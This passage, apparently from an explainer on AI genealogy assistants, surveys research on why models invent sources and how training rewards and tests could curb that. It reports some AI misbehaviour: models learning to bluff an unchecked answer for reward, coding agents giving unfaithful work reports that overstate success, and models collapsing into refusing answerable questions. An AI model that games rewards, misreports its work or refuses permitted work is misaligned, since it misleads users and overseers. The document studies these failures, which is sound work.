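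The hardest case is a user whose own results contradict the family tree. Saying nothing would withhold something important about the user's own life, and announcing a new father would turn one explanation into a fact. The assistant can report the conflict and let the user decide how far to go:

> You and your cousin share much less DNA than I'd expect from the relationship in your tree. The tree or the test could be wrong, or someone could have a parent the records don't show. Some explanations would involve living relatives. Would you like to go through the explanations, or check the test and the records first?

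## How could training make invented sources and relatives costly?

An assistant is more likely to follow reporting rules if its training rewards it for doing so, but much current training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this, starting with what a model can learn from text.

### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can handle new cases of things that follow patterns, such as spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text never states someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

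They estimate the errors this causes with a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a researcher has read 1,000 register entries, and 200 of them have a surname that appears nowhere else in the 1,000. The chance that the next entry has a new surname is then about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the problem of references to articles that don't exist.

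A weaver's baptism may appear in one online transcript or in none, so obscure ancestors are close to the worst case. The theorem doesn't fit them exactly, because it assumes the right answer is random, and names run in families. A guess that Thomas's father was called Robert would therefore do better than chance, but it would also look more convincing when wrong.

The result applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it doesn't make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain.

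### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests reward guessing, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On average, a random guess at Thomas Garside's birthday earns 1/365 of a point, and naming either of the two Thomas Hales earns 0.49. Answering "I don't know" about the birthday, or reporting that both Hales fit, earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails.

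This argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate of 4% suggests a developer can produce a cautious model even while these tests remain popular.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the user requires. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is:

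p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This average score is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only above that threshold. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Naming the lone Thomas Hale, at p = 0.96, scores 0.06/0.1 = 0.60 on average, so the model should name him. Naming either of the two tied men, at p = 0.49, scores −0.41/0.1 = −4.1 on average, so it should name neither.

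| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Lone Hale (0.96) | One of two Hales (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 | −4.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −3.0 | −50 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is the ratio L/G from the table of uses, where L is the harm from a false link and G is the loss from leaving out a true one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) also varies the penalty by use, and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 sets the threshold at about 99%, which would suit an inheritance claim.

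Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, so that one model can serve both a user choosing which register to read and a user claiming an estate. An early attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved much the same whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to the training arithmetic.

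The failed attempt used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Its algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread (the standard deviation). Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four are abstentions, which score 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1. Raising the penalty to 9 makes the average −4.5 and the spread 4.5, so the division cancels the increase and the results are again −1 and +1.

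He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold in the question rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, although 81% is well short of the 90% requested.

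The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. Averaged over all the thresholds, its accuracy was 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 points for the same model trained only to be right. A model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points under both kinds of training. The new training improved total scores on these questions, probably because the models answered fewer of them, but most of the answers they still gave were wrong. Of the eight test sets, this one is the closest to questions about a weaver, so a stated threshold would be weak protection for anyone relying on a model's memory.

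### Rewards for stating confidence accurately

A trainer can also have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

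For any given answer, the average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. Naming one of the two Hales with 100% confidence scores −0.02 on average, while naming the same man with 49% confidence scores 0.24.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, much as a lost register removes a key record. They compared this model with one trained only on whether its answers were right.

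| Measure | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The penalty made the model's confidence far more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. But when the model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidence in them still often added up to more than 100%. A program that gives each of two rival Hales a probability of 0.96 makes the same mistake.

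The reward for a right answer is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

However, this reward never makes abstaining the better choice. When the model states its true confidence, the average reward is p², which is positive for any answer that could be right. An answer that has no chance of being right, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The reward therefore favors naming one of the two Hales, even though the best report is that both fit. The assistant's software would have to compare the stated confidence with the user's threshold and withhold the name when the confidence is too low.

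### Rewards for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, took a simpler approach, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. Here are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters that could read retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
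| Abstaining treated as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a reward of 0, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half and the share of right answers still rose. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

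This is a large improvement, but it isn't enough for a lineage. When the model chose to answer, it was right about three-quarters of the time. At a 90% threshold, it would average −1.18 points per question, which is worse than never answering. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are.

Later methods adjust the reward for abstaining according to the question. *TIAR* derives an ideal value for abstaining that runs from +1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It estimates how often the model can answer each question, then changes the reward for abstaining if the model starts refusing too often or too rarely. *Abstain-R1* subtracts points when a model abstains on a question it could have answered. Without that penalty,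 needless refusals rose substantially.

### Scoring a lineage one claim at a time

A lineage contains many claims, and how a trainer divides them up affects what the model learns. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as wrong if it contains even one falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

Suppose a line has eight links, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, and the threshold is 0.9. Scoring each link separately gives an average of 0.5 points per link, so the model earns an average of 4 points for presenting the line. Scoring the line as a single claim gives an average of −2.4 points, because the whole line has a 0.66 probability of being right, so the model should withhold it.

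A trainer could score each link and, separately, whatever the model reports about the line as a whole. Scoring only the links teaches the model to present a line that has a one-in-three chance of containing an error without warning the reader of that overall risk. A model scored only on the whole line learns to withhold seven good links because the eighth is weak.

Claim-by-claim scoring also rewards padding. If every true statement earns a point, a model can raise its score by adding that the parish had a church and that weavers used looms. The trainer should therefore decide in advance which claims count.

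### Paying for sources the model opened

All of these rewards depend only on whether an answer is true, not on where the model got it. Suppose a model names fathers from memory, is right 80% of the time, and invents a register reference for each one. A reward based only on the father's name would then reinforce an invented reference four times out of five.

A computer can check much of a provenance claim. It can look in the software's log to see whether the model opened the cited record, then compare the claim with the record's text. Gemini's references for Francis Beaton's will would have failed the first check if Gemini had opened nothing, and the second if it had opened Lazarus Swett's will instead.

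The following scoring scheme is a proposal, not a tested method. It uses the 90% threshold for the father and adds a penalty of 10 for an invented source:

| Answer to "Who was Thomas's father?" | Father | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right man, from a record the model opened | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| No name, with an accurate list of searches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong man, from the cousin's real baptism entry | −9 | 0 | −9 |
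| Right man, with an invented source | +1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong man, with an invented source | −9 | −10 | −19 |

A name that the model offers as an unsourced lead would score 0 whether it is right or wrong.

The fourth row is the most open to dispute, because the user has received the right father. But the user can't tell this lucky answer from a wrong one. Anyone who looks up the invented reference will find nothing, or another family's record, and may reject the right man. Training that rewards inventions when they happen to be right also produces wrong ones.

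The penalty works only if the checks catch enough inventions. With these numbers, a model that is certain of the father gains by inventing a source if the checks catch fewer than one invention in ten. Checks against a log should catch far more, provided that the software writes the log and the model can't change it.

Experiments on other tasks support rewarding only evidence that a program can check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), small models judged whether short programs contained a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which software can test, or it could answer "correct", which tests can't prove. "Correct" was rewarded without being checked, so a model could always earn the reward by giving that answer, even about a buggy program, which the researchers call bluffing.

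As a rough rule, the models stayed honest when the reward for tested evidence, multiplied by their success rate at producing it, exceeded the reward for the unchecked answer. For a model that succeeds 66% of the time, the reward for tested evidence has to be about one and a half times as large. In three runs on logic puzzles where that reward was slightly too small, the models ended up giving the honest answer only 20% to 47% of the time. When only answers with valid evidence earned a reward, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

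Opening registers is also slow and often fails. If an unsourced "his father was Robert" received nearly as much reward as a sourced answer, a model would probably learn to stop looking. Rewarding one kind of evidence too heavily causes a different problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for finding bugs to about three times the break-even level, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A large bonus for reporting conflicts between records might similarly teach an assistant to report conflicts that don't exist.

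Source checks can use the log to confirm that a model opened a page, but the model may still have answered from memory. To detect this, a trainer could alter some records, as Abbas and colleagues did, and reward the model for reporting the altered version. A mistake in the reference transcript could also make an honest reading look like an invention, so training should use records that people have transcribed carefully.

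### Training a model to report its own inventions

Another proposal is to use the log to help train a model to admit what it made up. After each answer, the model would list every detail that didn't come from a record it opened, and the trainer would compare this list with the log.

Training would have to reward the list separately from the answer. If an admission lowered the answer's score, the model could score higher by leaving inventions off the list. A bonus for each admission would instead reward it for inventing more things to admit. An accurate "nothing to report" should therefore earn as much as an accurate admission.

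There is some reason to think a model could do this. After one of their models had learned to bluff in training, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from its internal activity, using a simple detector they had fitted before the training. The model still had the information, but this doesn't show that it would report it when asked.

Training should reward only admissions that the log can confirm. A log could have shown whether Gemini opened the register for Lyn James, but not whether its explanation for the quire numbers was true. Rewarding explanations that the log can't confirm would teach a model to write confessions that sound convincing, whether or not they are true.

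### Models that learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a heavy penalty for errors can teach a model to stop answering. The model learns from the answers it gives, so once it nearly always abstains, it has hardly any answers from which to learn that answering is rewarded. Trainers usually add a force that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but this force fades at the same rate.

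Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from almost 100% to below 1%, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The probability fell just as quickly in a larger model and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

This collapse can happen when a model that answered every question would lose points on average. At a 90% threshold, that happens whenever the model is right less than 90% of the time, as it probably would be on a realistic set of genealogical problems. He and colleagues avoided the collapse, perhaps because they mixed high thresholds with low ones at which answering gained points on average.

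Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question during training and state its confidence. Their reward is much like that of Damani and colleagues but gives more weight to being right. The threshold applies only later, when people use the model. In their tests, this raised the share of questions the smaller model answered from 47% to about 80% and also raised its accuracy. The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the tests don't show that a model's written percentages would work equally well.

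This arrangement makes sense for identity and kinship claims, because the records are real and the user's purpose should set the threshold. It would be a mistake for claims about sources, because a model that has to answer "Where is Francis Beaton's will?" during training has to invent a reference when it has found none. The model must always be allowed to answer that it found no source.

### Empty hedging and fooled graders

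If every abstention earns 0, a vague paragraph about common surnames earns as much as a report that names both Hales and suggests which record to check next, so training gives the model no reason to do the extra work. *Abstain-R1* partly addresses this by splitting the reward on unanswerable questions between declining to answer and explaining what is missing. An intermediate split gave the best results. In genealogy, the reward for explaining could depend on whether the model named the serious candidates and listed its searches accurately, which a program can check.

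Trainers often use another language model as the grader, and it may accept a wrong answer that looks right. Kalai and colleagues warn of this problem in benchmarks graded by language models. If a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability p + a(1 − p). With *a* at 20%, the confidence above which guessing scores better than abstaining falls from 90% to 87.5%, which does little harm. With *a* at 90%, it falls to zero, so even a baseless guess scores at least as well on average as abstaining.

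Wei and colleagues found similar results when three different models graded their system, with the share of wrong answers ranging from 18.2% to 20.2%. But those graders were given the correct answers. A grader that sees only "PROB 11/221/421" cannot identify it as Lazarus Swett's will, and it might accept nine out of ten such references. The grader needs the log and the catalogue.

### New kinds of records

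A model may be well calibrated on the records it trained on and overconfident on others. In Damani and colleagues' model, the gap between confidence and accuracy was seven times as large on unfamiliar question sets as on familiar ones. Genealogists could easily run into the same problem when a model trained on American censuses reads a German parish register.

A model can also look well calibrated on one kind of record by coincidence. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to be right, and its confidence was nearly always between 85% and 100%. It looked well calibrated on one set of questions because it happened to be right about 90% of the time, but it was just as confident on sets where it did badly.

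The source checks transfer to new kinds of records more easily than calibration does. The log records whether the model opened a register, even if nobody knows how well calibrated the model is on that kind of register.

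## How can an assistant be tested for invented lineages?

Testers can check an assistant for invented lineages by adapting methods from audits of AI-generated citations. These audits mostly use news articles and academic papers, which anyone can look up online.

### Two audits with opposite rankings

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by journalism researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an extract from each article that an ordinary Google search would trace to its source within the first three results. They gave every tool each extract, asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded all 1,600 answers by hand.

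More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2025) tested the free versions of eight chatbots by asking each for ten academic references in each of five fields. The researchers checked the author, year, title, publication and page details of all 400 references by hand. They found that 26.5% were entirely correct, 33.8% were real works with some details wrong, and 39.8% were wrong or invented.

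Grok 3 came last in the Tow Center's test but first in this one, where 60% of its references were entirely correct and it invented none. Copilot, which had declined to answer most often in the Tow Center's test, invented all 50 of its references. It reused the same ten references in every field, changing only the titles and journals.

The tasks probably explain much of this. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista let the chatbots choose any relevant works, so a chatbot could do well by naming famous textbooks. Only 12.9% of the book references were wrong or invented, compared with 78% of the journal articles. The Tow Center asked for one particular article. A genealogist also needs one particular record, so an assistant's success with famous works is a poor predictor of how well it will handle a parish register.

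### Three ways a citation can fail

A test needs separate checks for whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is about the right person.

The easiest invention to detect is a source that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. When an address didn't work, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of addresses had no copy and had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool that ran this check, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses it had flagged.

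A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

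Some of those failures may come from the grading. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, and judged every source separately. A lineage test shouldn't judge records separately, because a baptism and a will may together support a kinship claim that neither supports alone.

An assistant can also state a claim more firmly than its source supports. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, used one AI agent to look for support in a report's cited documents and another to look for evidence that limited or contradicted its conclusions. A model then scored each conclusion. They found material overstatement in 25% to 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. In a family history, this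 kind of overstatement would turn "probably his father" into "his father". Searching for contrary evidence could help there too, since it might turn up another candidate, such as a cousin.

Sources about the wrong person are the hardest to catch. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes first checking whether a cited document exists and concerns the same subject as the claim. This would catch Lazarus Swett's will, but it could easily miss a source about a cousin with the same name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives the example of two women called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. The answer key for a lineage test therefore has to identify specific people, not just their names.

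### A proposed lineage test

The test would start with registers in which researchers have established which entries refer to the same person, using evidence withheld from the assistant. Dasanaike checked the North Carolina voter matches this way, using identification numbers that were not given to the programs. Old parish registers have no such numbers, but pension files, wills and deeds can serve the same purpose.

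For each question, the answer key needs both the true answer and the answer that the visible records support. A pension file hidden from the assistant might prove that Thomas Hale became the carpenter, while the census entries alone match him equally well to the carpenter and the farmhand. An assistant that names the carpenter has guessed correctly but claimed more than its evidence supports.

The test would mix ordinary questions with six kinds of trap:

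| Trap | How to build it | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same-name decoy | Include a cousin of similar age | Pick the right man if some detail separates them; otherwise name both |
| Removed parent record | Take out the baptism that names the parents | Report that the records searched don't identify them |
| Conflicting entries | Include two records that give different fathers | Report both, with reasons for any preference |
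| Copied error | Include five online trees with the same wrong father and one register that contradicts them | Follow the register, and explain that the trees may share a source |
| Person who never existed | Ask about an invented name in a real parish | Report that the register has no such entry |
| Someone else's catalogue number | Supply a real reference to another man's will | Point out whose will it is |

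The test should include the copied error because *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which research agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

Each question asked with a record removed should also be asked with the record present. If the record is a baptism and the assistant names the same father both times, it probably isn't relying on the baptism. *RefusalBench* (2025) makes similar changes to documents, for instance by replacing a price with "an undisclosed amount".

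Changing one detail at a time also helps, because a wrong title and a wrong identifier are different errors with different remedies (*Source or It Didn't Happen*, 2026). *CiteAudit* (2026) combines artificial errors of this kind with false citations found in real papers. A lineage test could likewise include Gemini's references for Francis Beaton.

The wording of a question can change the result. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a benchmark of more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, includes some questions about whether a thing exists and others that assume it does. On a sample of the terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 6% of questions about existence but 42% of questions about meaning. The lineage test should therefore include both "Does this register list an Elias Garside?" and "When was Elias Garside baptised?"

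Testers should run each question with and without search tools. Without tools, the assistant has only its memory, so when asked about an obscure person it should nearly always say that it has no record. With tools, it should search a frozen copy of the catalogue and registers, so that every assistant has the same evidence. A third run, with the relevant records pasted into the question, would help testers tell whether errors come from poor searching or poor judgement.

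Testers should repeat each run, because the same question can produce different answers. The Tow Center, which asked each question only once, warned about this variation. Testers should also vary the number of searches allowed, since an assistant that does well after two searches may do badly after fifty.

### Asking how the assistant found the answer

After each answer, the tester would ask "How did you find this?" and compare the reply with the software's log. The tester should grade the original answer first, because a later retraction doesn't help a user who never asks.

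Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for AI agents that write software in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 of the agents' reports against records of what the agents had done, and 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, the most common fault was overstating success. A genealogy assistant would make a similar error if it said it had checked every register for a parish after opening only one.

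Yang and colleagues put claims that the records couldn't settle in a separate category, and a lineage test should do the same. Gemini's explanation for its quire numbers would belong in that category.

Software could do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that scored 93% on a measure giving equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

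### What to measure

No single number covers all these failures. The test should report at least eight:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Invented-reference rate | References that don't exist or lead to a different record, as a share of references given |
| Unsupported-kinship rate | Kinship claims that the cited records, taken together, don't support, as a share of kinship claims made |
| False-link rate | False links as a share of links made |
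| Missed-link rate | True links not made, as a share of true links available |
| Accuracy when answering | Right answers as a share of answers given |
| Share answered | Answers given as a share of questions |
| Brier score | The average squared gap between stated probability and outcome |
| Whole-line accuracy | Lines with every link right, as a share of complete lines presented |

A model's ranking can depend on whether its rate of invention is calculated over all its responses or only over those that give a reference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate over all responses, at 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time and invented 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude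 Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%. Both rates matter to a genealogist, because Opus gave users fewer false references overall, but each reference it gave was more likely to be false.

References also need checking field by field. When models in this study named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97% of the time but the right author list only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the co-authors were invented. The equivalent error in a baptism entry would be giving the right child and date but the wrong mother.

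Graders also have to check abstentions for false claims. Jung and Gonen examined 64 answers in which models had abstained, and 17% contained a false claim about something related. For example, an assistant might correctly report that it found no record of Elias Garside but then invent a brother for him.

### A bold assistant and a cautious one

Suppose two assistants each try to find the same 100 men in a later census. Only 80 of the men are in it, so any link for the other 20 is false. The bold assistant names a match for all 100 men and the cautious one for 56, and both give every link they make a probability of 95%.

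| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Right links | 75 | 54 |
| False links | 25 | 2 |
| No link made | 0 | 44 |
| Plain accuracy | 75% | 54% |
| Accuracy when answering | 75% | 96% |
| Share answered | 100% | 56% |
| False-link rate | 25% | 4% |
| Missed-link rate | 6% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Average score with a 9-point penalty | −1.50 | +0.36 |

Abstaining earns no credit under plain accuracy, so the bold assistant scores 21 points higher than the cautious one. Even if the cautious assistant got credit for the 19 cases in which it rightly made no link, the bold one would still lead 75 to 73.

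The penalised score reverses the order. At a 90% threshold, a false link costs 9 points:

Bold: (75 − 9 × 25) / 100 = −1.50

Cautious: (54 − 9 × 2) / 100 = 0.36

The cautious assistant scores higher whenever the penalty for a false link is more than about 0.91 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 48%. Someone who only wants to know which register to read next could reasonably prefer the bold assistant.

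Caution can sharply reduce the number of lines an assistant completes. Suppose a line needs eight links, the file contains the right record for each, and the assistants' errors and abstentions are independent. The bold assistant presents every line and gets 60% of them entirely right. The cautious one completes only 5% of lines, of which 86% are right. The test should therefore report how many lines each assistant completes, and give credit for an accurate partial line that marks the gap.

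The Brier scores aren't quite comparable, because each covers only the links the assistant made. Testers could ask the assistant for a best candidate and a probability in every case, even when it would otherwise abstain, but not for archive references.

A hundred cases are also too few for a firm verdict. With two false links in 56, the cautious assistant's actual rate of false links could be as high as 12%. A rate above 10% would make its penalised score negative, so the test would need several hundred answered cases.

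### Errors in the answer key

Public family trees offer many lineages to test an assistant against, but some of those lineages may be wrong. Price and Richins, in *Achieving Complete Coverage for the 1910 U.S. Census on the Family Tree*, suggest checking the predictions of linkage methods against FamilySearch's shared tree, which has more than 1.2 billion profiles and which anyone can edit. But their software created profiles for 13.1 million people directly from the 1910 census, and a profile copied from the census will repeat its mistakes. The software left out couples with large age gaps, partly to avoid recording step-parents as biological parents, but this filter can't catch every case.

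Even a small error rate in the key matters when the penalty is high. If 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to make two errors in every hundred answers. At a 99% threshold, where each error costs 99 points, it would score:

(98 − 99 × 2) / 100 = −1.0

Testers can guard against errors in the answer key by building it from original records and having a genealogist review any case in which several assistants give the same "wrong" answer.

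Models may also have been trained on public family trees, which the run without search tools helps to detect. If an assistant correctly names obscure men's parents without any records, far more often than guessing common names would explain, it has probably memorised the answers. To reduce this problem, testers can use newly transcribed registers and keep some questions private. Outsiders can't check the answer key for private questions, so testers should publish each batch once they retire it.

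### Disagreement and unresolved cases

Experts won't always agree on what the records support. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had pairs of graduate students classify citation errors in 50 sentences from an AI research system, and a third person settled disagreements. The pairs' agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic grader matched the final labels 76% of the time, which is too low to reliably tell two good assistants apart.

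A lineage test could use the same arrangement, with two genealogists working independently and a third to arbitrate. They should write out their reasoning, as the Genealogical Proof Standard requires, so that others can challenge the answer key. If they still disagree, the test should accept any answer that sets out the competing conclusions fairly.

Using AI models instead of genealogists would be risky. For *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether the names in each of 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. They agreed on only 42% of pairs. Both matched seven pairs with high confidence, and one of those matches was false. The models had apparently relied on the two researchers' shared co-authors and overlooked their different Korean given names.

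Some identities will stay unresolved however many experts look at them. The test should include these cases, but in a separate group that doesn't count towards the false-link and missed-link rates. Graders can still check whether the assistant names every serious candidate and avoids choosing one. Unlike in the MHER benchmark, the instructions shouldn't reveal that the case is open.

### Proving that a record doesn't exist

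A failed search can make a real record look invented. Topaz and colleagues classed a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of four indexes. One of these, OpenAlex, recovered 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. Jung and Gonen kept only terms with no exact match in 3.4 billion documents, but a later web search for a sample of these terms suggested that 4.6% existed. Archival records are even harder to check because many aren't in any index.

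The best test is to ask the assistant about a closed collection. A team that has transcribed a whole register can certify that it contains no entry for an Elias Garside, but nobody can prove that no one of that name was ever baptised in England. *HalluLens* (2025) similarly checks invented names of animals, plants and medicines against fixed lists. Catalogue numbers are easier to check, because a tester only has to open the file to see whose will it is.

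An invented name may also belong to a real person elsewhere. Jung and Gonen note that a model may replace a made-up term with a similar real one and answer about the real one without saying so. If an assistant describes a real Elias Garside from another county, the grader should record a wrong-person error, or a fabrication if the assistant also places him in the register.

When an assistant searches the open web, testers will be unable to confirm or refute some of its claims. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written biographies of philosophers with the online database Wikidata. For Kuno Fischer, the model gave a birth date of 22 April 1824 and Wikidata gave 23 July. The paper warns that such a mismatch may be a model error, extra knowledge or a fault in the reference data.

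The test should report the rate of invented references as a range. If graders can prove that 12 out of 100 references are invented and can't settle another 8, the rate is between 12% and 20%. Two assistants whose ranges overlap may have to share a rank until someone checks the unsettled references in the archive.
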